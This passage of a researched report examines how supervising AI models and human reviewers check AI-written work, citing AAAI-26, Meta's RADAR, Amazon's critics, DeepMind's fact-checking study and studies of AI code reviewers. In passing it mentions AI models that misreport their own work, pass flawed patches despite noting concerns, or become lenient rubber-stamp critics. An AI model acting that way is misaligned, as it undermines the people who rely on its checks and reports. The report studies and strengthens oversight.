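Microsoft said in its launch post that Critique would be the default in Researcher. In September 2026, however, according to its help page, Critique was still available only to members of Frontier, the early-access programme, who had to select it from a menu. An administrator must also allow the use of Anthropic's models. Microsoft warns that Frontier features may change before general release.

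### Sending flags to people: the AAAI-26 conference

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, also used a second model to check AI-written text, but that model could only raise flags for people to inspect. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that the conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-written review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation. They cost less than a dollar per paper, and the system wrote all of them in under a day.

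OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote each review in stages. It then reread its draft against the paper, looked for unsupported claims and factual problems, and revised the draft. After that, a different OpenAI model, o4-mini, examined the finished review. The organisers did not give o4-mini the paper or GPT-5's instructions, and did not tell it that an AI had written the review. It looked for two groups of problems:

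- In the review: names of the paper's authors, offensive language, possible bias about gender or geography, and missing sections.
- In the paper, as far as the review revealed them: ethical concerns, clues to the authors' identities and breaches of conference rules.

The results went into a spreadsheet, and Biswas and colleagues read every review that o4-mini had flagged for one of these problems. They found several papers that broke the anonymity rule, for example through acknowledgements or a link to a personal website. A few others raised ethical concerns, including possible breaches of software licences. The human organisers could then deal with these faults in the papers. The study doesn't give the number of flags or the share that were correct, so we can't tell from it how well o4-mini performed.

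Because o4-mini wasn't given the paper, it had much less text to process, but it couldn't detect whether a review had misread an equation. The main defence against such errors was GPT-5's check of its own work, and models tend to miss their own factual errors. In a survey after the reviews came out, authors and committee members rated statements about them from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that a review contained technical errors scored an average of 0.22 points higher for AI reviews than for human ones. Respondents also complained of factual errors and misreadings in written comments. An organisation that copies this design should use it to check conduct and format, and arrange a separate check of the facts.

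Biswas and colleagues did test one kind of fact, the citations in AI reviews. They ran all 1,356 citations from 100 randomly chosen reviews through GPTZero, a commercial tool that looks for invented references. It labelled two citations as fake and eight as uncertain. People checked these ten and found only one mistake, a real paper with the wrong venue. The tool's precision was therefore 10%, but people had only ten citations to look up. The researchers report no manual check of the 1,346 citations that the tool accepted.

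The organisers also ran 30% of the papers through the main review stages and inspected the output by hand before they processed the rest. Any organisation could copy this step at low cost. A fault in the instructions would then have affected some of the drafts instead of all 22,977.

### Letting low-risk changes pass: Meta's RADAR

An AAAI review that o4-mini passed still went to people who had human reviews of the same paper. Meta allows some AI-written code into its products without any human review at all. In the year that Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and a falling share of changes received a review within 24 hours. Meta built RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, to approve the safest changes and leave the others to people. ("Diff" is Meta's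 name for a proposed change, much like a pull request.)

Many of the AI-written changes come from *runbooks*, which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting code that no program uses any more. A change from a runbook has to pass five stages:

1. RADAR looks at the runbook's last 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, people must have rejected or reversed few of its changes, and it must have produced enough changes for the record to mean something.
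2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
3. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. A runbook with a strong record can pass changes in the safest 50%, and others only those in the safest 20%.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as added tests or corrected formatting, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. One sign of risk is enough to disqualify the change.
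5. An approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. It then enters the codebase.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can pass per day, from 10 to 2,000, which limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices. Teams can set their own risk limits, and at least one part of Meta effectively skips the third stage for automated changes and relies on the language model. The default limit for human-written code is much stricter, allowing only the safest 5% of changes.

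The layers make up for one another's weaknesses. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would go unflagged, and only the remaining stages could stop them.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. These figures don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because Meta selected the changes for being low-risk. Routine deletions would probably cause fewer incidents than new features, whoever reviewed them. Both rates also include about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not add itself, so they are not the rates for changes that passed without a person reviewing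 them.

A fair test would randomly send half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random assignment. They also report that safety held steady after Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. However, they ran no statistical test, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

The evidence on speed has problems too. The median time in review was 35% lower for RADAR than for human review. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long.

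Still, the rule that work from each source needs human review until that source has a good enough record is useful outside software. The hospital could stop human review of weekly stock summaries after two months without a serious defect, and resume it after the first one. It would need enough summaries to judge, though. If 8% of them were defective, as in the running example, there would still be a 19% chance that 20 in a row were sound. Someone would also have to check every summary during those two months, because defects could otherwise go unnoticed.

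### Several layers: Amazon's product pages

Amazon combines model checks with corrections from the people who use the result. Mihir Bhanot, its director of personalisation, describes on the company's website a pair of models that adapt product information to individual shoppers. If the first model writes a description that is too generic or leaves out a feature the shopper cares about, an "evaluator" model flags the problem, and the system uses that feedback to improve the text.

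In another system, one language model writes a product listing for a seller and another validates it. A listing that fails goes back for a new attempt. Amazon then asks the seller to accept or edit the draft. According to AWS's *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), sellers accept nearly 80% of drafts. This acceptance rate measures approval and only loosely reflects accuracy, since a busy seller may accept a wrong measurement without reading it or change a correct title as a matter of taste.

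Automatic retries can also let defective work through. If the validator wrongly passes one defective draft in five and the model keeps making the same mistake, at least one of the first four drafts will probably pass. An organisation should therefore limit the number of retries and send the remaining failures to a person, along with the earlier drafts.

A third system fills in product details such as dimensions and materials. In *How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale*, Arici presents it as a way to improve accuracy while reducing costs. Small models extract the details, and other small models criticise the results. If they agree, the system stores the answer; otherwise, a larger model investigates using expensive evidence such as customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history. (Amazon calls this larger model the supervisor, but the small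 critics are the supervising models in the sense used here.) The larger model decides the answer and records a lesson, which the small models receive when they handle similar products. The design also includes a queue for human review.

Amazon treats agreement between the small models as grounds for high confidence. But as the evidence on shared errors shows, two models can easily agree on the same mistake, and this system would then store it without further investigation. Amazon's main measure of progress is a fall in disagreements, which it expects as the models learn, but disagreements would also fall if the critics approved everything. Amazon warns against such "rubber-stamp" critics and recommends instructing them to challenge each answer.

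Evidence from outside the models can show which of the two has happened. Sellers correct or appeal against wrong details, and customers return products that don't match the description. If disagreements fall while returns for wrong descriptions rise, the critics have probably become too lenient. Amazon feeds these signals back into the system and reports that error rates fell continuously, but publishes no figures.

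Amazon's experts can also check the collected lessons instead of samples from millions of outputs. A lesson can improve or damage thousands of listings, so each one deserves a more careful review than a single listing would. The approach needs a large volume of outputs, and Amazon considers it less suitable where there are few cases to learn from. A hospital that writes 1,000 reports has no comparable stream of returns and would need people to look for the errors.

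### How much reading remains

The running example shows what an organisation gains from routing and what it gives up. Suppose that a person now needs 10 minutes to check a report, instead of the half hour assumed earlier for a careful review. The hospital has three choices:

| What people read | Reports | Hours | Defective reports found | Defective reports that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 167 | 80 | 0 |
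| Only flagged reports | 102 | 17 | 56 | 24 |
| Flagged reports and a random 10% of the others | 192 | 32 | About 58 | About 22 |

Reading only the flagged reports saves 150 hours and lets 24 defective reports through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reports are for. If each missed defect creates an hour of extra work, the hospital still saves 126 hours overall. If each creates ten hours, the hospital loses 90 hours, and reading every report would be better.

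The table assumes that people notice every defect, which is doubtful in 10 minutes. If they notice 80%, 16 defective reports get through when they read everything, and about 35 get through when they read only the flagged ones (24 missed by the model and 11 by the readers).

The main value of the random sample is that it gives the hospital an estimate of how many defective reports the supervising model misses. The estimate is rough, because there is about an 8% chance that a sample of 90 will contain none of the 24 missed reports, and the model would then appear to have missed nothing. The sample adds little to the number of defects found. Checking the flagged reports takes 17 hours and finds 56 defective ones, while checking the sample takes 15 hours and finds about two more.

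The hospital could instead spend the 15 hours on the 90 unflagged reports that support its largest purchases. It would probably find about as many defects, and finding them would save more money. But those reports may be easier or harder to check than the rest, so the result would be a poor guide to the other 808. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive mistakes and also measure its supervising model needs to read some reports that support large purchases and some chosen at random.

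### Who remains responsible

When work passes without a human reading it, the human decision comes earlier. If a RADAR change causes an outage, nobody will have approved that particular change, but someone at Meta will have approved the runbook and set the risk limits. An organisation should record who makes such decisions, just as it records who dismissed a flag. Otherwise the analyst may assume the IT department is responsible for the check, while the IT department assumes she has read the report.

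The European Union's AI Act sets out some of these responsibilities for "high-risk" systems. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The refrigerator comparison would almost certainly not be high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants normally would be, and a tool that writes discharge letters might be if it counted as a medical device.

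Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight has to suit the risk and the setting, and the Act doesn't generally require a person to read every output. For certain remote biometric identification systems, however, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

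Article 26 covers the *deployer*, which is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious risks;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

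The Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", so a supervising model can help those people but can't replace them. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants could have a second model look for overlooked qualifications, but it would still need someone with the authority to reject the ranking and enough time to do so. An employee who has to clear 500 rankings an hour would hardly have the necessary support.

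These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law which took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Other laws, including those on data protection, medical safety and employment, apply in the meantime.

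Article 50, which the Act set to apply from 2 August 2026, may also affect organisations that publish AI-written reports. It requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A check by a supervising model alone would probably not qualify. If the hospital published an AI-written guide to vaccine storage, it would need either to label the guide as AI-generated or to have someone review it and take editorial responsibility for it.

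## Presenting flags so that people still judge for themselves

Someone who is responsible for a report can still leave the judging to the supervising model. *Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's judgement when checking it yourself would have shown it was wrong. A person can over-rely on a supervising model by accepting a wrong flag or by treating the absence of flags as proof that the work is sound.

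The hospital's analyst avoided the first mistake by looking up the flagged price on page three. If she had trusted the flag, she would have replaced a correct price with a wrong one. The second mistake is harder to avoid because nothing on the screen prompts her to look. If the model missed an error on page seven, she will find it only by reading that page as carefully as she would have without the check.

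The running example shows how much harm the second mistake can do. Suppose the analysts used to find half of the 80 defective reports themselves, so 40 went out. The supervising model catches 56. If the analysts read the unflagged reports as carefully as before, they find 12 of the remaining 24, and 12 go out. If they stop reading unflagged reports, all 24 go out, which is still fewer than 40. But at the strict threshold described earlier, the model catches only 32. If the analysts then stopped reading the rest, 48 defective reports would go out, and the hospital would be worse off than with no supervising model.

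*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives some evidence that flags shift reviewers' attention. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from a review by ChatGPT Plus. When they started from ChatGPT's review, they adopted an average of 89% of the problems it raised. Many of those problems may have been real, so this doesn't prove over-reliance. More worryingly, the developers concentrated on the parts of the code that ChatGPT had pointed to. They found more trivial problems than they did unaided, but the AI review did little to help them find serious ones or save time. This was a small experiment with a 2024 model, but a newer model's flags could draw attention away from unflagged code in the same way.

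### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives much more detail about how the display affects people's judgement. The study tested people and a fact-checking model on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

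The fact-checking model checked claims against web pages and returned a verdict, an explanation and quotations as evidence. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

The human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Jain and colleagues selected them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 raters checked sentences using their own web searches, without help from the model.

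| Who decided | Correct | Approximate errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% | 478 |
| Majority vote of the raters | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, but people also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it got 60.5% right and the people's majority vote got 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts on those sentences with the people's raised the overall score to 89.3%. The score rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its explanation or verdict.

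Both combined scores depend on several people voting on each doubtful sentence. In the round with evidence, individual raters got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right, and their majority vote got 84.5%. With one person per sentence, the final score would have been about 89.8% instead of 91.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on, so an organisation that copied the method should expect a slightly smaller gain.

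### How the display changed people's answers

To find the best display, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups with about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different form of assistance:

- One saw only the AI's searches and their results.
- One saw those results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Two saw the AI's overall verdict, one of them with a confidence score.
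- Two saw the evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts, one of them with a confidence score.
- Two saw reasoning or confidence without a verdict.
- One saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

The table gives individual raters' results on the 280 doubtful sentences, for the forms with the most complete figures.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
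|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45%, calculated from the other published figures, means that people who saw a wrong verdict with an explanation did worse than chance, even though they could see the evidence and search the web. The same display helped most when the AI was right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing only the evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong.

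Adding a confidence score didn't keep wrong verdicts from misleading people. The AI had low confidence on every sentence in this comparison, so the scores shown were low. Yet when the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with a score still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the drop was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

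The debate display probably failed for a different reason. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides. They suspect raters ignored the display.

The study provides stronger support for the finding that explained verdicts can mislead people than for the finding that evidence alone helps them. The over-reliance on explained verdicts was far too large to be likely due to chance. The benefit of evidence alone was less certain (p = 0.023), and it was the best result among nine displays. Even if none of the displays had any effect, at least one would look that good roughly 10% of the time.

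Explained verdicts may still be the better choice when the AI is usually right. If people responded to other sentences as they did to these, showing reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing evidence alone once about 74% of the AI's verdicts were correct. In the running example, 80% of flags are correct at the strict threshold and 55% at the middle one. The hospital might therefore show the reasoning and verdict for its most reliable kinds of flag and only the evidence for the others. The 74% figure is a rough guide, because people may respond differently when the AI is right more often.

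Warnings and financial incentives, two common remedies for over-reliance, did not prevent it. Every assisted display carried a warning that the information could be misleading, and raters were told in a tutorial to be critical of it. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues promised to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. Raters who saw explained verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every form of assistance also slowed raters down, so an organisation shouldn't expect a better display to save reading time.

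### What changed with practice

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they got 74.1% right without help, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their score to 70.0%.

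This makes the 91.3% in the first table harder to interpret. The round that produced it was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice. In the later round, AI and people together scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Letting people decide the doubtful cases was still useful, but the evidence display added almost nothing.

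An organisation should therefore test its display again once staff know the work. Experts may need less help than these raters did, and a pharmacist who has checked thousands of doses may do better without seeing the model's conclusion.

The raters in the study were crowd workers with no stake in the text, and they judged only single sentences. An analyst who has to defend a purchase might check more carefully, or she might have less time. With a nine-page report, she also has to judge things that don't come up in a single sentence, such as whether the recommendation follows from the facts. The Gemini answers date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Current models would probably make fewer errors, though those errors might be more convincing.

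The raters also judged a sentence that was put in front of them, so the study can't show whether people would have overlooked an unflagged error elsewhere in a long document. The published results combine wrong verdicts of "inaccurate", which resemble false alarms, with wrong verdicts of "accurate", which resemble clean results on defective work.

### Choosing what the reader sees first

The safest lesson from the study is to show the evidence before the model's verdict when flags are often wrong. The hospital's screen could show the sentence on page six beside the line in the test report, with the question "Do these failure rates match?" The analyst would see 1% and 11% and reach her own conclusion. She could then click to see the model's explanation, suggested correction and confidence, all of which the hospital would still record.

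This design differs slightly from the one Jain and colleagues tested, because their evidence display never revealed a verdict and this one reveals it after a delay. The analyst can also infer from a question about a figure that the model flagged it, unless the screen sometimes includes questions about figures the model judged correct. Adding those questions would make the model's verdict harder to guess but would take more of her time.

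A stronger measure is to ask for a first judgement before showing any flags. Jain and colleagues did not test this, but they cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that it can reduce over-reliance. Judging every sentence would be tedious, so the hospital could ask the analyst to choose the three facts the recommendation most depends on and check them against their sources before she sees the flags. Unlike showing evidence first, this would also make her examine some of the report without the model directing her attention.

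People may not like having to judge the work before they see the AI's flags. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, in which developers used one version of a tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial measured preference, so it doesn't show which version led to better reviews. A reasonable compromise is to require a first judgement only for work where a mistake would have serious consequences.

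Holding people accountable for their decisions may also help them judge for themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The paper proposes that AI companies select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them to an auditor without help from AI. Nobody has yet piloted these audits at a leading AI company. In a simpler version, a hospital's head of purchasing could occasionally ask an analyst how a report reached its recommendation.

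### What a clean result should say

A green tick or the word "approved" invites the reader to stop checking. A clean result should instead tell her what the supervising model examined, what it left out and how often such results have been wrong. For the refrigerator report, it might read:

> The model raised no flags. It compared 31 figures with the documents this report cites. It could not open two other documents, and it did not check whether the recommendation is sound or look for missing safety warnings. Last quarter, staff read 90 randomly chosen unflagged reports and found serious defects in two.

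The list of unchecked items has to be specific to the report. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which appears on every page, doesn't help the analyst decide where to look. If she knows the model couldn't open a manufacturer's warranty, she can read it herself. The software, rather than the supervising model, should compile the list of opened and unopened files, because the software has a record of them and the model might misreport its own work.

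A single verdict can also hide the checker's concerns. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the patch worked but passed it anyway. In another 106, it passed the patch without raising any concern. A screen that shows only "passed" makes these cases look the same. For important work, the hospital could list such concerns under a heading like "Noted but not flagged". For routine work, the extra reading would probably not be worthwhile.

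The case for using a detailed message instead of a plain "no flags" is weaker than the case against explained verdicts. It is based on how flags drew developers' attention in the ChatGPT experiment, and on the fact that people can't follow up a gap they don't know about. Neither shows that the detailed message makes people read more carefully. An organisation can test this by giving half its staff the detailed message and the other half "no flags", then comparing how many errors each group finds in unflagged reports.

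### Are people reviewing AI-written code less carefully?

Experiments last hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens when people review AI-written work every day for months. Records of software review cover longer periods, and four studies from 2026 have used them to look for signs of declining scrutiny, with conflicting results.

The clearest sign that scrutiny declines comes from people who reviewed AI agents' work repeatedly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. People also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code as they gained experience. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same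 projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in number of comments. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found a similar rise in approvals, but it isn't independent confirmation because it used the same collection of pull requests. It also found that half of the reviewers' comments had 11 words or fewer, so the number of comments is a crude measure of attention.

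Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026 in open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Human comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026 they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code.

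Those falls may reflect higher volume more than reduced effort. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on three times as much code, the number of comments per line would fall to about a third of what it was. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but examining each line less closely. For 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests, mostly through automation, even the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell, from about 50% to below 30%, partly because the mix of active projects changed.

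*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, similar to the rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

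Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions. Many developers wrote that AI's clean, conventional style made them less suspicious and that heavy workloads led colleagues to approve code after a quick skim. Others said they read AI-written code more suspiciously than a colleague's. These accounts suggest why different teams could move in opposite directions, but they are opinions, and some of the writers sell review tools.

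Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each. Among the pull requests that were reviewed, people reviewed without AI in only 8% of the agent-written ones, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test. A count of human comments would include these instructions, which may involve little judgement of the code, and would miss careful readers who approved a change without commenting. Duma and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof of weaker oversight.

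None of these studies shows that supervising models make people less careful. They mostly examine how people review code that an AI wrote, and none compares similar teams with and without an AI reviewer. Growing volumes of code, better coding agents and changes in the projects could all produce the same trends. To isolate the effect of a supervising model, researchers would need to hide its flags from a random half of reviewers and count the serious defects each half found. The ChatGPT experiment with 29 developers came closest, but it was too small and too old to settle the question.

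## What deployments and independent studies have found

OpenAI and Anthropic have published results for their own AI code reviewers, and researchers have studied similar tools in hundreds of open-source projects. The results seem to conflict, since Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but open-source projects adopt only about one in six of the code changes AI reviewers suggest.

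### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's figures, from December 2025, mostly describe how people respond to the reviewer's comments. Authors change the code after 46% of comments on Codex-written pull requests and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive, but they don't say how many reactions there were, and people who ignore a comment may not react to it at all. By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI.

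Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix later. That would be better evidence than reactions because it concerns the code itself, but they give no number, and better code-writing models could also explain the drop.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a slower and more expensive design. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to verify each bug, discards the false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. The developer receives a summary, along with comments on specific lines, and a person still has to approve the change. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, depending on the size and complexity of the change.

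After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case, it flagged a small change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

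The rise from 16% to 54% is in the share of pull requests that received substantive comments, not in defects found, and Anthropic doesn't define "substantive". If the whole rise comes from the tool and a review costs $20, each additional pull request with substantive comments costs about $53 (20 ÷ 0.38). That is easily worth paying to catch a broken login system, but not to get a suggestion to rename a variable. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, some developers doubted that the price and the 20-minute wait would be practical for teams with many changes. Another objected that Claude was reviewing code it had written.

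### Replaying past failures

Later figures from both companies give some idea of how much the reviewers miss. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a test at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog's engineers reconstructed old pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on each one. The engineers responsible for the incidents said Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten of them, or about 22% of those examined.

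OpenAI's test of Codex was hard because every change in it had already passed code review. But the test also favoured Codex, because the engineers knew what had gone wrong and could easily recognise a relevant comment. During the original review, the same comment might have appeared among several wrong ones, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms Codex raised in the test.

In a similar test, described in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company doesn't explain how it decided that a review would have caught a bug. The higher figure doesn't show that Claude is a better reviewer than Codex, because the companies used different incidents and may have applied different standards.

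Both results suggest that a supervising model can prevent some serious failures that people overlooked, but would miss most of them. Ordinary bugs may be easier to find, but neither result shows what share of them the reviewers catch.

### Whether projects merge the change

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) tested the optimistic claims of companies that sell AI reviewers. It drew on a public collection of pull requests written by AI agents and compared 2,456 that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection.

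| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

The gap of 23 percentage points is too large to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show that AI review causes changes to fail. People usually decide what to merge, and they tend to comment on changes they care about. A pull request with only automated comments may be an experiment that nobody wanted. If 95 of the 281 were such experiments, the projects would have merged 68% of the rest, the same share as with human reviewers. A successful review can also lower the merge rate, because the project may reject a change after an AI reviewer finds a fatal flaw in it.

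Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that unhelpful comments were part of the problem. To measure this, they calculated the share of comments in each pull request that contained keywords about serious faults, such as crashes and security vulnerabilities, or important weaknesses, such as poor performance. That share was 30% or less in 59 of the 98 pull requests that projects had closed after only AI comments.

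Scoring comments by keyword can miss useful ones, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "This returns cents, but the invoice expects euros" describes a serious bug without mentioning a crash or a vulnerability. A bigger problem is that they scored comments only on the closed pull requests, so the comments on the 127 merged ones may have been just as unhelpful. The most frequent reviewer, on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's Advanced Security bot, which mainly posts the results of conventional code scanning. The researchers warn that correlation isn't causation, but still conclude that unhelpful comments contribute substantially to abandonment, which their data can't support.

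### Whether developers resolve the comment

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied individual comments instead of whole pull requests. They collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects and counted how many of the discussions someone had marked as resolved.

| AI reviewer | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 73% |
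| Cursor | 6,778 | 67% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 2,267 | 55% |

These results don't rank the tools by accuracy, because Copilot commented on a wide range of matters, including documentation and layout, while Cursor and Codex concentrated on functional defects, meaning code that does the wrong thing. Across all three tools in the study, developers acted on about 74% of comments about maintainability and 67% of comments about functional defects. This may be because a missing line of documentation is easy to add, while a suspected defect needs investigation. But the type of comment doesn't fully explain the differences between tools, because Cursor and Codex had quite different results despite their similar focus.

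The study also found that about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about functional defects. Readers could easily misquote this as developers having resolved 88% of the comments about functional defects.

Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of the others. The length, clarity and type of explanation made little difference. All these features together predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance, so the responses depended mostly on other factors, perhaps the project or whether the comment was right.

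To find out why comments stayed unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the author of the pull request had replied.

| What the author replied | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment, but did not mark it as resolved | 114 |
| The code is that way on purpose | 112 |
| The comment is wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| This needs more discussion | 36 |
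| Passed the task to an AI agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Will deal with it later | 25 |
| Other replies | 46 |

Almost a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had therefore succeeded. Among the others, the most common problem was that the AI reviewer lacked information about why the code was written as it was. In 64 cases, the code suited a project constraint that wasn't visible to the reviewer. A file of local rules, like the ones OpenAI's reviewer accepts, could prevent some of these false alarms.

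Experienced contributors wrote 81 of the 112 replies that defended the code as intentional, but only about half of the replies that called a comment wrong. An experienced developer is more likely to know why odd-looking code was written that way. A newcomer who received the same comment might therefore have made a needless change, which would have counted as a success for the reviewer.

According to the paper, its pull requests date from before the end of 2023, but Codex's reviewer did not exist then. The date is probably a mistake, so it is unclear which versions of the tools the study covers.

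### Whether the suggested code survives

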